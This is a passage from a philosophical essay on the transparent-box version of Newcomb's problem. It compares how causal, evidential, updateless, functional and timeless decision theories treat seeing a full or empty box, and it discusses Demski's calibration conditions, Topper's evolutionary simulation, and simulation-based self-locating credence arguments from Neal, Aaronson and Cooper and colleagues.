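MacAskill recommends something close to the second description. His "global" version of CDT judges acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two people gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, betrayal can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. On this view, taking the $1,000 when the large box is empty is the right act, but the right sort of person to be is one who would leave it. MacAskill denies that this makes the same thing both rational and irrational,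 because the act and the disposition are different things.

Calling it irrational to leave the $1,000 can affect what people do, because people who call an act irrational usually take that as a reason to avoid it. Someone who learns the global theory while looking at an empty box, and acts on its verdict about acts, takes the $1,000, and the predictor very probably predicted this. Nuclear deterrence raises the same problem with higher stakes. A government threatens retaliation so that it will never have to retaliate. If the enemy attacks anyway, the government has to choose whether to carry out the threat, which would kill millions of people and prevent nothing.

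### If the predictor is never wrong

If the predictor is infallible, there are no unlucky agents. An agent that always leaves the small box always finds the large one full, so it loses no money by planning to leave the $1,000 when the large box is empty, because it never faces that situation.

The empty-box case raises a doubt about whether the problem makes sense. Suppose an agent sees an empty box and is certain both that the predictor is infallible and that it would have one-boxed if the box had been full. The agent can then infer that it will take the $1,000. If it leaves the money, something it was certain of was false. Taken literally, the story allows the agent only one action, so it barely counts as a decision problem.

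We can avoid this by describing the predictor's question more carefully. We can treat the agent as a program that takes "full" or "empty" as input and returns a choice. The predictor runs the program on both inputs, fills the large box if the program returns "leave the small box" both times, and then runs it once more on the actual contents. None of the four policies leads to a contradiction. The program that always leaves the small box has a definite output for "empty", even though the final run never uses that input, just as a fuse can be rated to blow at 20 amps even if it never carries more than five.

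However, the repair changes the scenario from "the agent sees an empty box" to "the agent, or a simulation of it, receives an input that represents an empty box". If the agent always one-boxes, only the simulation ever receives that input. Such an agent should therefore treat the sight of an empty box as evidence that something in its picture of the world is wrong. It can honestly suspect that it is the simulation or that the predictor is fallible. The second is easy to believe, since nobody has grounds for ruling it out completely.

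With the 99% predictor, the agent can also learn something about itself from what it sees. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that it always leaves the small box and that it doesn't. An agent of the first kind finds an empty box 1% of the time, and an agent of the second kind 99% of the time, so an agent that sees an empty box should be 1% confident that it is the first kind. It shouldn't then reason that it may as well take the $1,000 because it is evidently the sort of agent that does. The empty box is evidence about how its deliberation will end, but that doesn't give it a reason to end it that way.

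### Advising an agent and designing one

In *Coherent Care*, Demski tries to explain why judging an agent should take into account situations it may never meet. He contrasts two ways of doing decision theory. In one, an adviser tells someone already facing a choice what to do. The adviser needs to know only the agent's beliefs and desires at that moment and the actions open to it, which Demski calls a decision-point. At the empty box, the choice is between nothing and $1,000, and the adviser can ignore the predictor's rule because it has already been applied.

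A designer has to choose a decision procedure before knowing which decision-points it will meet. For the designer, a decision problem is a process that takes in a whole procedure and produces a course of events and a payoff, possibly with some randomness. Along the way it can consult the procedure at several decision-points, including imaginary ones, though it can't inspect the procedure's code. The transparent-box problem fits this description well. (Demski's main example uses the full-box rule, but what he says about leaving the small box beside an empty one requires a rule like the either-way rule, which he lists among the variants.)

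The designer's definition also lets us ask whether a procedure fits into a problem. Demski's example of a bad fit is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. But an agent that knows it follows CDT knows that it will smoke whether or not it has the lesion, so it can't believe that the statistics linking smokers to lesions apply to it. The story gives the agent beliefs that would be false of agents like it. An adviser who looks only at the decision-point can't notice this.

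Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it hands to the procedure match what really happens when that procedure is in place. He offers two ways to make this exact:

- **Observation calibration:** whenever the procedure receives an observation, its beliefs must equal the true probabilities given that observation. If the observation never really occurs, the condition demands nothing.
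- **Subjective-state calibration:** whenever the problem consults the procedure in a certain state of belief, for any purpose, those beliefs must match the real frequencies across all such consultations.

The transparent-box problem satisfies observation calibration. With the 99% predictor, an agent that sees an empty box is certain that it is empty, and the box is in fact empty whenever an agent really sees it empty. The predictor may also work out what the procedure would do on seeing an empty box when the box will be full, but this doesn't matter because nobody really observes anything during the prediction. If the predictor is infallible, an agent that always one-boxes never sees an empty box, so the condition has no cases to apply to.

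Subjective-state calibration is stricter. If the predictor consults the procedure about an empty box and then fills the box, it has made the procedure certain of something false. To fix this, Demski has the predictor present only what *appears* to be an empty box, to an agent that knows it might be imaginary and gives that possibility its proper probability. Guaranteed Payoffs then doesn't apply, because the agent is never certain that it is facing a real empty box. An agent that updates can now have an ordinary reason to leave the small box, since its answer may determine whether the real box gets filled.

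Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he says he might come to think the two conditions equally expressive. He also dislikes that the stricter condition assumes a view about how an agent should reason about which of several instances it is. Under that condition, if the predictor consults the procedure and then ignores the answer, the frequencies still change and the agent's beliefs elsewhere may have to change with them, whereas under observation calibration the ignored answer has no effect.

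Observation calibration also creates a problem for EDT. An agent that is sure to leave the small box must assign probability zero to taking it, and EDT can't calculate the expected utility of an act with probability zero. Demski's preferred fix is a "trembling hand", meaning that the agent performs every available act with at least some tiny probability.

Lewis had already resisted requirements of this kind. In a passage from *Causal Decision Theory* that Demski quotes, Lewis allows that an agent with full self-knowledge may never face a Newcomb problem, but thinks decision theory should also cover what is rational for an agent without it. An adviser would naturally want this, but Demski replies that a designer doesn't add flaws on purpose, and that it's unfair to give a procedure false information and then blame it for its choice.

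If we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average payoff, one-boxing wins and UDT is optimal. But Lewis and Schwarz reject judging by average payoff, and a better definition of "decision problem" doesn't refute them. It does show that the designer's question is well posed, and that with a 1% error rate the designer can't dismiss the empty box as a case that never arises.

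Demski has a further argument against treating the two questions as separate. He thinks of an agent as many decisions that serve a common purpose, as a shark's skin and an animal's search for food serve the whole creature, and he holds that good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against one another. An agent that takes the $1,000 from beside an empty box spoils the prospects of the same agent before it looked. Whether that counts as infighting depends on what the agent at the empty box wants. If it cares only about how much money it ends up with in the world where the box is empty, then leaving the $1,000 is a pure sacrifice, and Demski allows that such an agent may reasonably choose by its updated beliefs. (On a related view, looking into the box changes what people care about as well as what they believe.)

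He also admits that UDT has the drawback of needing a prior. An adviser who uses EDT needs only the decision-point, and one who uses CDT also needs information about causes. The decision problem doesn't supply a prior, so the UDT procedure must include one. An agent that wakes up in front of an empty box can't tell from the box how often agents like it find a full one, and without some such number it can't tell whether leaving the $1,000 is part of a good policy or a waste.

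Given the stipulated 99%, the agent knows that the box is empty, that the $1,000 is real, and that nothing it does now will bring it a million. A critic who calls its choice irrational can point to the $1,000 it knowingly gives up, but not to any false belief about the boxes.

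## Functional decision theory: supposing that a box seen to be full were empty

An agent that follows UDT leaves the $1,000 beside a full box because doing so is part of the best policy. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the same choice by a different calculation. The agent sees the million, considers what would follow if its decision procedure output "take both", and concludes that the large box would probably be empty. The agent seems to be denying what it sees, so whether FDT distorts belief depends on exactly what the agent is supposing.

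### The two hypotheticals

FDT treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number. They say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and if one were a different color, the other would still be pink. They think that a good forecast depends on the agent's decision function as the displays depend on addition.

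To evaluate an act, a CDT agent changes the act in its model of the world and recalculates whatever the act causes. An FDT agent instead changes the output of its decision function and recalculates everything that depends on that output, including other people's forecasts of it. Yudkowsky and Soares draw these dependencies as arrows in a graph whose nodes are variables. For the transparent boxes, the graph has one node for the decision function's output on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty one. The prediction depends on the first output and on whether the predictor is accurate. The prediction determines what the agent sees, and so which of the two outputs becomes its act.

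A CDT agent that sees the million updates its probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona, and she uses what she sees only to choose which node to change. Because she sees a full box, she changes the output for "full" and compares two hypotheticals.

Suppose first that the output is "one-box". There is a 99% chance that the predictor is accurate, in which case the box is full and Fiona gets $1,000,000. There is a 1% chance that the box is empty, and then the other node determines what she does. If *q* is the probability that she takes both boxes in that case, one-boxing is worth $990,000 + $10*q*.

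Now suppose that the output is "two-box". There is a 1% chance that the predictor errs and Fiona gets $1,001,000, and a 99% chance that she faces an empty box, so two-boxing is worth $10,010 + $990*q*. One-boxing is better whatever *q* is. If she would take the $1,000 beside an empty box (*q* = 1), one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing is worth $11,000, the same values UDT assigns to the corresponding policies.

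The formula Yudkowsky and Soares give for this step also includes the observation that the box is full, but they leave it out of their arithmetic. If they included it, the agent would count only the cases in which the box is full, and so would take both boxes.

The second hypothetical is therefore mostly about finding the box empty, rather than about taking both of two full boxes. Fiona supposes that her procedure would output "two-box" if it were shown a full box, and under that supposition the box is empty 99 times out of 100.

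### Is this a distorted belief?

A doctor holds up a test strip with one line on it and tells her patient, "If you had the infection, there would be a second line here." She can see that there is no second line, but she supposes that there is one because the line depends on whether the patient is infected.

Fiona treats the contents of the box in the same way. A critic can object that the comparison fails because an infection causes a line, whereas her decision doesn't cause the contents of the box. But the objection is to how she chooses, not to what she believes about the money.

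Her side bets confirm this. If a bookmaker offers her the $1,000 ticket on a full box for $999, she buys it for the same reason as a UDT agent and then leaves the small box behind.

She also does not expect the million to vanish if she touches the small box. If a muscle spasm made her arm sweep up both boxes, her act would change but the output of her procedure would not. By her own graph, the large box would stay full and she would be $1,000 richer.

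Schwarz complains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares often blur this distinction, writing as if the empty box were what the agent would get if it performed the act. On the ordinary reading of English, someone who takes a box gets what is in it. He grants that if the predictor is very reliable, there is another reading, on which one reasons backward from the act to the forecast. But he advises them to drop all such claims and say only that the agent supposes that FDT recommends the act. That's good advice, and it also helps answer the charge of distortion, because a supposition about what FDT recommends doesn't conflict with what the agent sees.

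### Updating on the full box and still one-boxing

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) describes a predecessor of FDT that lets the agent update on what it sees. Like FDT, it treats the decision as the output of an abstract computation, and the agent returns the output with the best expected result. On seeing the large box, a timeless agent becomes certain that it is full. The agent still takes only that box, because it reasons that the box would have been empty if its computation had returned "take both".

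The usual recipe for counterfactuals in causal models shows how these steps fit together. Suppose the agent initially thinks it is equally likely to one-box or two-box on seeing a full box. After seeing one, it updates and is now 99% confident that the predictor read the agent correctly. It then changes its output to "two-box", keeps its 99% confidence in the predictor, and recalculates the contents. The box is then empty with probability 99%, and one-boxing and two-boxing are again worth $990,010 and $11,000, respectively.

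So an agent can one-box on a full box without being updateless. It only has to let the contents vary in its hypotheticals, which it can do while holding the ordinary posterior. This makes the timeless agent an especially clear case of one-boxing without distorting belief, since its certainty about the box is an explicit step in its reasoning.

But on this way of doing the calculation, the agent's choice depends on what it expected itself to do. Suppose it was 99.5% sure beforehand that it would two-box. A full box is then evidence that the predictor made a mistake, and the agent's confidence that the predictor read it correctly falls to about 33%. It uses that 33% in both hypotheticals, finds two-boxing better, and takes both boxes as it expected to. Fiona avoids this because she never treats the full box as evidence about the predictor. The timeless agent also loses money by updating in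 other problems, where it sees something that none of its outputs could have changed, such as how a coin fell.

### Updatelessness and logical causation

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* splits FDT into two parts. Its graphs give each variable a second node for the rule that governs it, so the agent's decision rule has its own node, and the prediction depends on that node. The updateless part is to set this node without conditioning on what the agent has seen.

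The other ingredient is a logical notion of causation. Suppose two agents with identical source code play a prisoner's dilemma. Physically altering how one copy compiles would leave the other unchanged. FDT instead imagines that the code itself compiles differently, which changes both copies.

Combining these distinctions, and adding evidential reasoning as a third way to link a choice to its outcome, gives six theories:

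| Theory | Opaque large box | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| FDT with updating | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

With transparent boxes, only the updateless theories one-box. Updateless CDT does so using ordinary physical causation, because the predictor's forecast physically depends on the agent's rule. Among the updateless theories, logical causation makes a difference only against the twin.

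The updating agent in the third row two-boxes, while the timeless agent updates and still one-boxes, because the two calculations use the observation differently. In the paper's formula, updating means that the observation stays true in every hypothetical, so the box is full whether the agent takes one box or two, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The timeless agent updates first and then lets the contents change when it compares acts. One-boxing here therefore requires updatelessness only if updating includes holding the observation fixed during that comparison.

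### If the procedure had answered differently

If Fiona's procedure returns "one-box" for a full box, that result is mathematically necessary, just as 6288 and 1048 necessarily add up to 7336. In her second hypothetical, she therefore has to suppose something impossible, and Schwarz says there are no good models of how to do that. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the large box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

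He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent, since the agent would be certain of basic arithmetic and also of something that arithmetic rules out. It's also unclear how much else should change when we suppose that the procedure's output is different here. If its outputs for other problems change too, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

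MacAskill makes a similar point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The closest world he can imagine in which a sum has a different answer is one with different laws of nature and no atoms, which is no help in choosing between boxes. He says FDT is a "promissory note" until someone explains these suppositions.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, but they regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change if the procedure's output were different, and people seem able to answer such questions.

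The example from mathematics is less helpful than it looks, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, whereas Fiona is almost certain that she one-boxes. The point about narrow questions is better, since it's fairly clear with the boxes which forecast goes with which output. But Yudkowsky and Soares give Fiona this information in a ready-made graph, and they say that working out such graphs from observation and experiment may be FDT's largest open problem. The problem is easier for CDT, because researchers can in principle learn what an act causes by assigning acts at random.

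Another reply is that every theory has this problem. Yudkowsky points out that any deterministic agent considers outputs that its procedure will not return. He thinks the causal theorist is worse off, because she pictures a world in which the predictor's simulation and the agent run the same computation and get different answers, which she could know to be impossible. A timeless agent doesn't yet know which of the worlds it pictures are impossible. The critical essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* answers that CDT doesn't hold the initial conditions fixed, so a causal theorist never has to picture a world in which they determine one act and the agent performs another. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the causal theorist can also give the simpler answer that taking both boxes when the large one is full is possible, since it happens to one two-boxer in a hundred.

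Schwarz suggests that the agent can avoid impossible suppositions by supposing "I am the kind of agent who two-boxes here", which is true of some possible agents and false of others. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor forecasts the agent's actual function, so the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. Their objection is convincing for the twin, who runs the original code whatever the agent imagines about itself. It is much less convincing for the boxes, since a predictor that examined a different kind of agent would have made a different forecast. An agent following updateless CDT reasons in roughly this way and one-boxes. Impossible suppositions are therefore a serious problem for FDT as a general theory, but an agent can one-box on a full box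 without them.

### What counts as the same procedure

MacAskill also imagines a predictor that goes only by nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. Nothing in this predictor resembles the agent's decision procedure, so FDT treats the connection between choice and prediction as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Demski suggested to him that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this result. MacAskill replies that FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

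With transparent boxes, though, accepting it seems right. An English agent that resolves to leave the $1,000 finds the large box empty just as often as other English people do, so the agent gains nothing by resolving to do so.

Drawing the line between correlation and prediction is harder. We could start with a gene that merely correlates with one-boxing and make the process more like a predictor in tiny steps. MacAskill finds it implausible that one such step could change what is rational. This is less troubling if dependence comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow when they discuss imperfect predictors. The recommendation would then change at the point where the two options have equal expected utility, as it does in any theory that maximizes expected utility. But this reply requires a measure of how much a forecast depends on a procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't supply one.

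MacAskill thinks that whether a simulation runs the agent's procedure depends on how we choose to read its symbols, so he doubts that there is anything to measure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign in front of results where ours shows none, and omits it where ours shows one. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same on both, but the same function if its meaning is reversed on the foreign one. He thinks that nothing in the machinery determines which reading is correct.

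A defender could reply to MacAskill that the contents of the large box don't depend on how anyone interprets the symbols in the predictor's machine. If the agent had been built to two-box, the machine would have ended up in a different physical state and the box would be empty. This answers MacAskill in the case of the boxes, but it relies on physical causation, so it doesn't settle whether two programs that have never interacted are running the same procedure.

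FDT's supposition can also extend to other people's earlier decisions. In a case that Schwarz calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having children, although he can be quite sure that he already exists. A one-boxer may accept this recommendation despite the man's certainty, since the agent who sees the full box is just as sure that the million is there. But the recommendation is much harder to accept when following it makes the man miserable and the earlier decision was someone else's.

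### A simulated population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, hoped to settle the matter by simulating 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT, over 100 generations. In each generation, every agent faced a 99% accurate predictor 100 times under the full-box rule. The large box held 10,000 or nothing, and the small box held 1,000.

After each generation, the program copied 1% of the agents, favoring high earners, and removed 1%, favoring low earners. It also reassigned 0.1% of the population to a random type. The FDT agents spread so quickly that even a population that began with only CDT agents reached the same outcome after 200 generations.

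The simulation's result follows almost directly from the payoffs. An FDT agent expects 99% × 10,000 + 1% × 1,000, or 9,910 per round. A CDT agent expects 1% × 11,000 + 99% × 1,000, or 1,100. If one type earns nine times as much as the other and reproduction depends on earnings, the simulation adds little to this calculation.

Topper also ran six versions with random payoffs between 1 and 1,000,000 and a random accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly took over in three of them, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%. By Topper's formulas, one-boxing pays more only if the small prize divided by the large one is less than 2 − 1/*p*, where *p* is the predictor's accuracy. Otherwise FDT agents two-box and earn the same as CDT agents. If we draw two payoffs at random and call the larger one the large prize, the condition holds about 61% of the time, so three runs out of six is unsurprising.

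The simulation's result depends as much on the choice of environment as on the payoffs. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor rewards people for being two-boxers. A predictor like that would have favored CDT. Two-boxers already accept that one-boxers get richer under the full-box rule. The simulation also couldn't test the agents' beliefs, because it rewarded them only for what they did. Agents that left the small box because they wrongly thought its banknotes were fake would have spread just as fast.

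## A predictor that runs simulations: one-boxing by changing one's beliefs

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent. Under the full-box rule, it shows a detailed copy of the agent a full large box, and fills the real box if the copy leaves the $1,000 behind. An agent that sees the million then can't tell whether it is the real chooser or the copy. If it takes seriously the possibility that it is the copy, it can follow CDT, update on everything it observes, and still take one box.

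### One choice in two places

The statistician Radford Neal (2006) gives an early version of the argument, for the opaque box, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He recalls writing a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) arrived at the argument independently in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*.

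With transparent boxes, the calculation goes as follows. Let *p* be the agent's credence that it is the copy. If it is the copy, its choice causes the real box to be full or empty. One-boxing gets the real chooser $1,000,000, while two-boxing leaves the real chooser with an empty box and the $1,000 beside it, so one-boxing gains $999,000. If the agent is the real chooser, the million is already there and one-boxing costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

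*p* × $999,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000

which is true whenever *p* is greater than 0.001. If the agent thinks it equally likely to be the copy or the real chooser, one-boxing is better by $499,000. (For the opaque box, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, put the advantage at $499,500. The real chooser can't respond to the contents there, so a full box is worth exactly a million more than an empty one.)

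A predictor that runs simulations can still make mistakes. Neal suggests that a careless assistant could sometimes fill the wrong boxes after an accurate simulation. If the assistant gets one box in a hundred wrong, the copy's choice changes the chance of a full box by 98 percentage points instead of 100, and the threshold for *p* rises from 0.1% to about 0.102%.

This reasoning has no updateless step. The agent conditions on seeing a full box and compares acts by their effects, using its posterior. It learns less from seeing the full box than it seemed to, because the copy sees one too. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, since the agent isn't certain what each option pays. If the agent sees an empty box, it knows that it isn't the copy, because this predictor never shows the copy an empty box, so it takes the $1,000. It therefore follows the policy that UDT ranks highest under the full-box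 rule. The agent's doubt about whether it is the copy also changes what EDT recommends, because its choice is again strong evidence about the real box.

Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would surely advise taking both. Neal answers that if the agent is the copy, the friend may not exist, and that a friend who does exist and understands the situation will advise taking one box. Neal's claim about her advice holds only if the friend may be a copy too. If she knew that the predictor simulates only the agent, she could infer from her own existence that the agent is real. By CDT's standards she should then advise taking both boxes, and an agent that was sure it could meet her only in reality should follow her advice.

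### What the argument takes for granted

Neal's argument requires that the agent could be the simulated copy, so it relies on functionalism, the view that a mind consists in the workings of a system, whatever the system is made of. On this view, an accurate enough simulation of a person is a conscious person. Someone who thinks simulations have no experiences can rule out being one because they experience seeing a box.

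The copy's evidence must also match the real chooser's. If the simulated boxes stood on a blue table and the real ones on a red table, a CDT agent at the red table would know it was the real chooser and would take both boxes.

Above all, the copy must care about the real chooser's money. The copy will never spend the million itself, so the $999,000 gives it a reason to one-box only if it wants the real chooser to be rich. Neal explicitly assumes either that the copy sympathizes with the real person or that the person always meant to give the money to charity. Aaronson, replying to a reader, likewise stipulates that a simulated agent aims to maximize its real counterpart's earnings.

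### How likely the agent is to be the copy

A probability about who or where one is, such as *p*, is a *self-locating credence*. There are two well-known rules for setting one. The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is that an agent should reason as if it were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. The agent leaves the probability of each possible history unchanged and divides it equally among the observers in that history. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) is that the agent should also treat its own existence as evidence for histories with more observers, weighting each history in proportion to how many it contains.

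An example from Cooper and colleagues shows the difference. A predictor tosses a fair coin before dealing with an opaque box. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, it simulates the agent and uses the simulated choice to decide, so it is right 75% of the time. The heads history contains one observer, and the tails history contains two, the agent and its copy. Under SSA, the agent gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits that equally between being the original and being the copy, so it is 1/4 confident that it is the copy. Under SIA, the three positions are equally likely, so it is 1/3 confident. The example has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability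 of 1/2 or 1/3.

Either answer is far above 0.001, so the dispute rarely affects the choice, but it can. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability *s* and otherwise fills the opaque box at random. One-boxing is the better policy, judged by the prior, if *s* is above 0.1%. A causal agent that uses SIA starts one-boxing at exactly the same threshold. A causal agent that uses SSA has a credence of only *s*/2 that it is the copy, so it two-boxes until *s* reaches about 0.2%.

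Dawn Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through several ways of simulating an agent that can see into both boxes. If the predictor tests the agent once with a full box and once with an empty one, there are two copies and one real chooser. The number of observers is always the same, so SSA and SIA both give the agent a credence of 2/3 that it is a copy. If instead the predictor runs the second test only when the first doesn't settle the prediction, and one test and two tests are equally likely, the credence is 3/5 under SIA and 7/12 under SSA.

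The two thirds needs a qualification, because an agent looking at a full box can rule out being the copy that saw an empty one. What remains is one copy, plus a real chooser whose box may or may not be full, and how likely it is to be full depends on what the agent tends to do. Under the full-box rule, with the usual 99% accuracy, both assumptions give these credences:

| What the agent expects to do on seeing a full box | Chance that the real box is full | Credence that it is the copy |
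|---|---|---|
| One-box | 99% | 50.3% |
| Either, with equal probability | 50% | 66.7% |
| Two-box | 1% | 99.0% |

Drescher sets aside agents with a strong inclination either way, and for an undecided agent, looking into the box doesn't change her figure. She worries that an agent inclined to one-box might undermine its own inclination, because seeing the full box it expected makes it more confident that it is real, and so more tempted to take both boxes. If the predictor always runs a simulation, this temptation is too weak to matter, since *p* never falls below one half.

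### Can suitable beliefs always be found?

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the method works beyond Newcomb's problem. Given any problem in which other things depend on the agent's policy, are there reasonable self-locating credences that let a causal agent choose the policy that is best according to the prior?

They describe each such problem by its *dependants*, the parts of the world whose behavior varies with the agent's policy, and by a *dependence function* for each. For example, if an agent takes one box with probability *x*, a 99% accurate predictor fills the large box with probability 0.01 + 0.98*x*. They build on a result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein for problems where every dependant is an exact copy of the agent. In these problems the agent can use *generalised thirding*, a form of SIA that sets its credence in being at a given decision point to that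 point's share of the expected number of times the agent chooses. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, with these credences, the best policy by the prior is always *ratifiable* for a causal agent, meaning that if the agent expects to follow the policy, it sees no gain in departing from it.

To extend this result to other cases, Cooper and colleagues try to replace each dependant with simulations of the agent. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma, Dorothea's twin Theodora wakes twice and chooses each time. The twins match imperfectly, as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking and followed the majority five times in six. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is real is 1/7.

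An exact model exists only if the dependence function can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients, so a function containing a square root has no exact model. If the function is continuous, with no sudden jumps, models with more and more simulations can approximate it, and some sequence of ratifiable policies in those models approaches the best policies in the original problem. A local method lets the agent's beliefs about the simulations depend on the policy it expects to follow, and requires the model to be right only about small departures from that policy. This works exactly when the function is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope everywhere.

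*Generalised generalised thirding* dispenses with the simulations. Each dependant gets a weight, ρ, and a rule that translates the agent's act into the dependant's behavior. The agent's credence that it is at point *s* is

P(s) = ρ(s) × N(s) / Σ ρ(s′) × N(s′)

where N(*s*) is the expected number of times that *s* occurs, ρ(*s*) is the weight of the dependant that acts there, and the sum runs over all the points *s′*. The weight and the rule together must reproduce the slope of the dependence function. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the function is differentiable, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that no small shift toward any act would improve, judged by the prior. The best policy is always among them. An appendix extends the proof to agents that make different observations, as the transparent boxes require.

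Other policies may also be ratifiable. In the twins' case, Dorothea does best by cooperating about 88% of the time, but defecting every time is also ratifiable, and so is cooperating about 36% of the time, the worst policy available to her. This problem doesn't arise under the full-box rule, because one-boxing is the only ratifiable response to a full box. Under the either-way rule, two-boxing in both situations is ratifiable too, so a causal agent may get stuck on that policy, as Dai's original algorithm could.

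The proofs also assume that the copies randomize independently. Suppose an agent may buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the copy doesn't buy, or in a random box if the copy buys neither. If the agent and its copy toss separate coins, the best policy is to buy a random box, which earns 50 cents on average. If their coins always match, the agent never finds the $3, so the best policy is to buy nothing. But an agent that expects to buy nothing thinks each $1 box has an even chance of containing $3, so it buys one. A program that generates its random numbers from a fixed starting value would always make the same random choices as its copy if the predictor copied that value.

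Finally, some dependence functions have jumps, as when a predictor leaves the box empty if there is any chance that the agent will two-box. Cooper and colleagues prove that for at least one problem with a jump, no acceptable theory of self-locating credence makes the uniquely best policy ratifiable. An acceptable theory must assign some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, must treat the agent's act as making each copy's matching act more likely, and must assign no credence to situations that never occur.

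### Honest doubt and adopted doubt

If the predictor really does run the simulation, the agent's doubt is not epistemic distortion. Something exists that has the agent's evidence and isn't the real chooser, and an agent that ignored it would be overconfident. The same is true of an empty box under the either-way rule, if the predictor simulates both situations. An agent that always one-boxes will find the real box empty only once in a hundred times, while one of its copies sees an empty box every time, so on seeing one it should be 99% confident that it is a copy. (Demski's stricter calibration condition demands this kind of uncertainty.)

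But a predictor might instead read the agent's source code and prove what it will output without running it, or rely on a psychological profile. Aaronson argues that no such shortcut could be reliable, because a person can base the choice on anything, even on whether the names in some childhood memory have an odd number of letters. Anything that can predict the choice must then be able to predict everything else about the person, and Aaronson counts anything that can do so as another instance of that person. When a reader doubted that prediction requires a complete emulation, Aaronson replied that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict the person's behavior. The reader then objected that the predictor only has to predict which boxes someone takes, which might involve a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that this choice could still depend on any feeling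 or memory the person cared about.

Aaronson's definition doesn't settle whether anyone inside the predictor sees a million dollars. Neal asks those who think accurate prediction is possible without simulation or backward causation for at least a hint of how it could work. One of Aaronson's readers suggested that if the simulation argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew it and accepted it. Many decision theorists have published their views on Newcomb's problem, so a predictor could forecast their choices by reading their work.

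Cooper and colleagues suggest another reason for an agent to identify with a prediction that isn't a simulation. Perhaps whether an agent might be a certain thing should depend only on how that thing behaves, so anything sure to act as the agent does counts as a copy. They also forbid self-locating credences to depend on the agent's utilities, so the agent can't raise its credence because a million dollars is at stake. This makes the method less like wishful thinking. Still, they describe their aim as finding "beliefs that *justify* good policies", and evidence does little to determine those beliefs.

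When the predictor uses a profile, the agent has no reason to prefer one weight for the prediction to another, whereas with real simulations it could go by their number. With the 99% predictor, an agent that expects to one-box may give the prediction a weight of 1. On seeing a full box, it is then 50.3% confident that it is the prediction, and it thinks that, if it is, its act changes the chance of a full box by 98 points. A weight of 2 makes it 66.9% confident and halves the effect to 49 points. A weight of 98 makes it 99% confident and reduces the effect to 1 point. All three weights lead to one-boxing. Because the agent's credence can be 50% or 99% on the same evidence, it isn't an estimate of anything.

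They also allow an agent to give credence to being something whose observations differ from its own. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colors, each can tell which twin she is, and a causal agent that uses this information will defect. To cooperate, she must keep some credence that she is the other twin even though she can see her own shoes, which is distortion by the definition used for the boxes.

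### A bet that reaches the copy

The side bet needs adjusting before it can detect any of this. In its original form, only the real chooser gains or loses money on the ticket. If the agent is the copy, buying the ticket costs nobody anything, and if it is real, the box is full. So the agent will pay up to $1,000 for a ticket that pays $1,000, however likely it thinks it is to be the copy.

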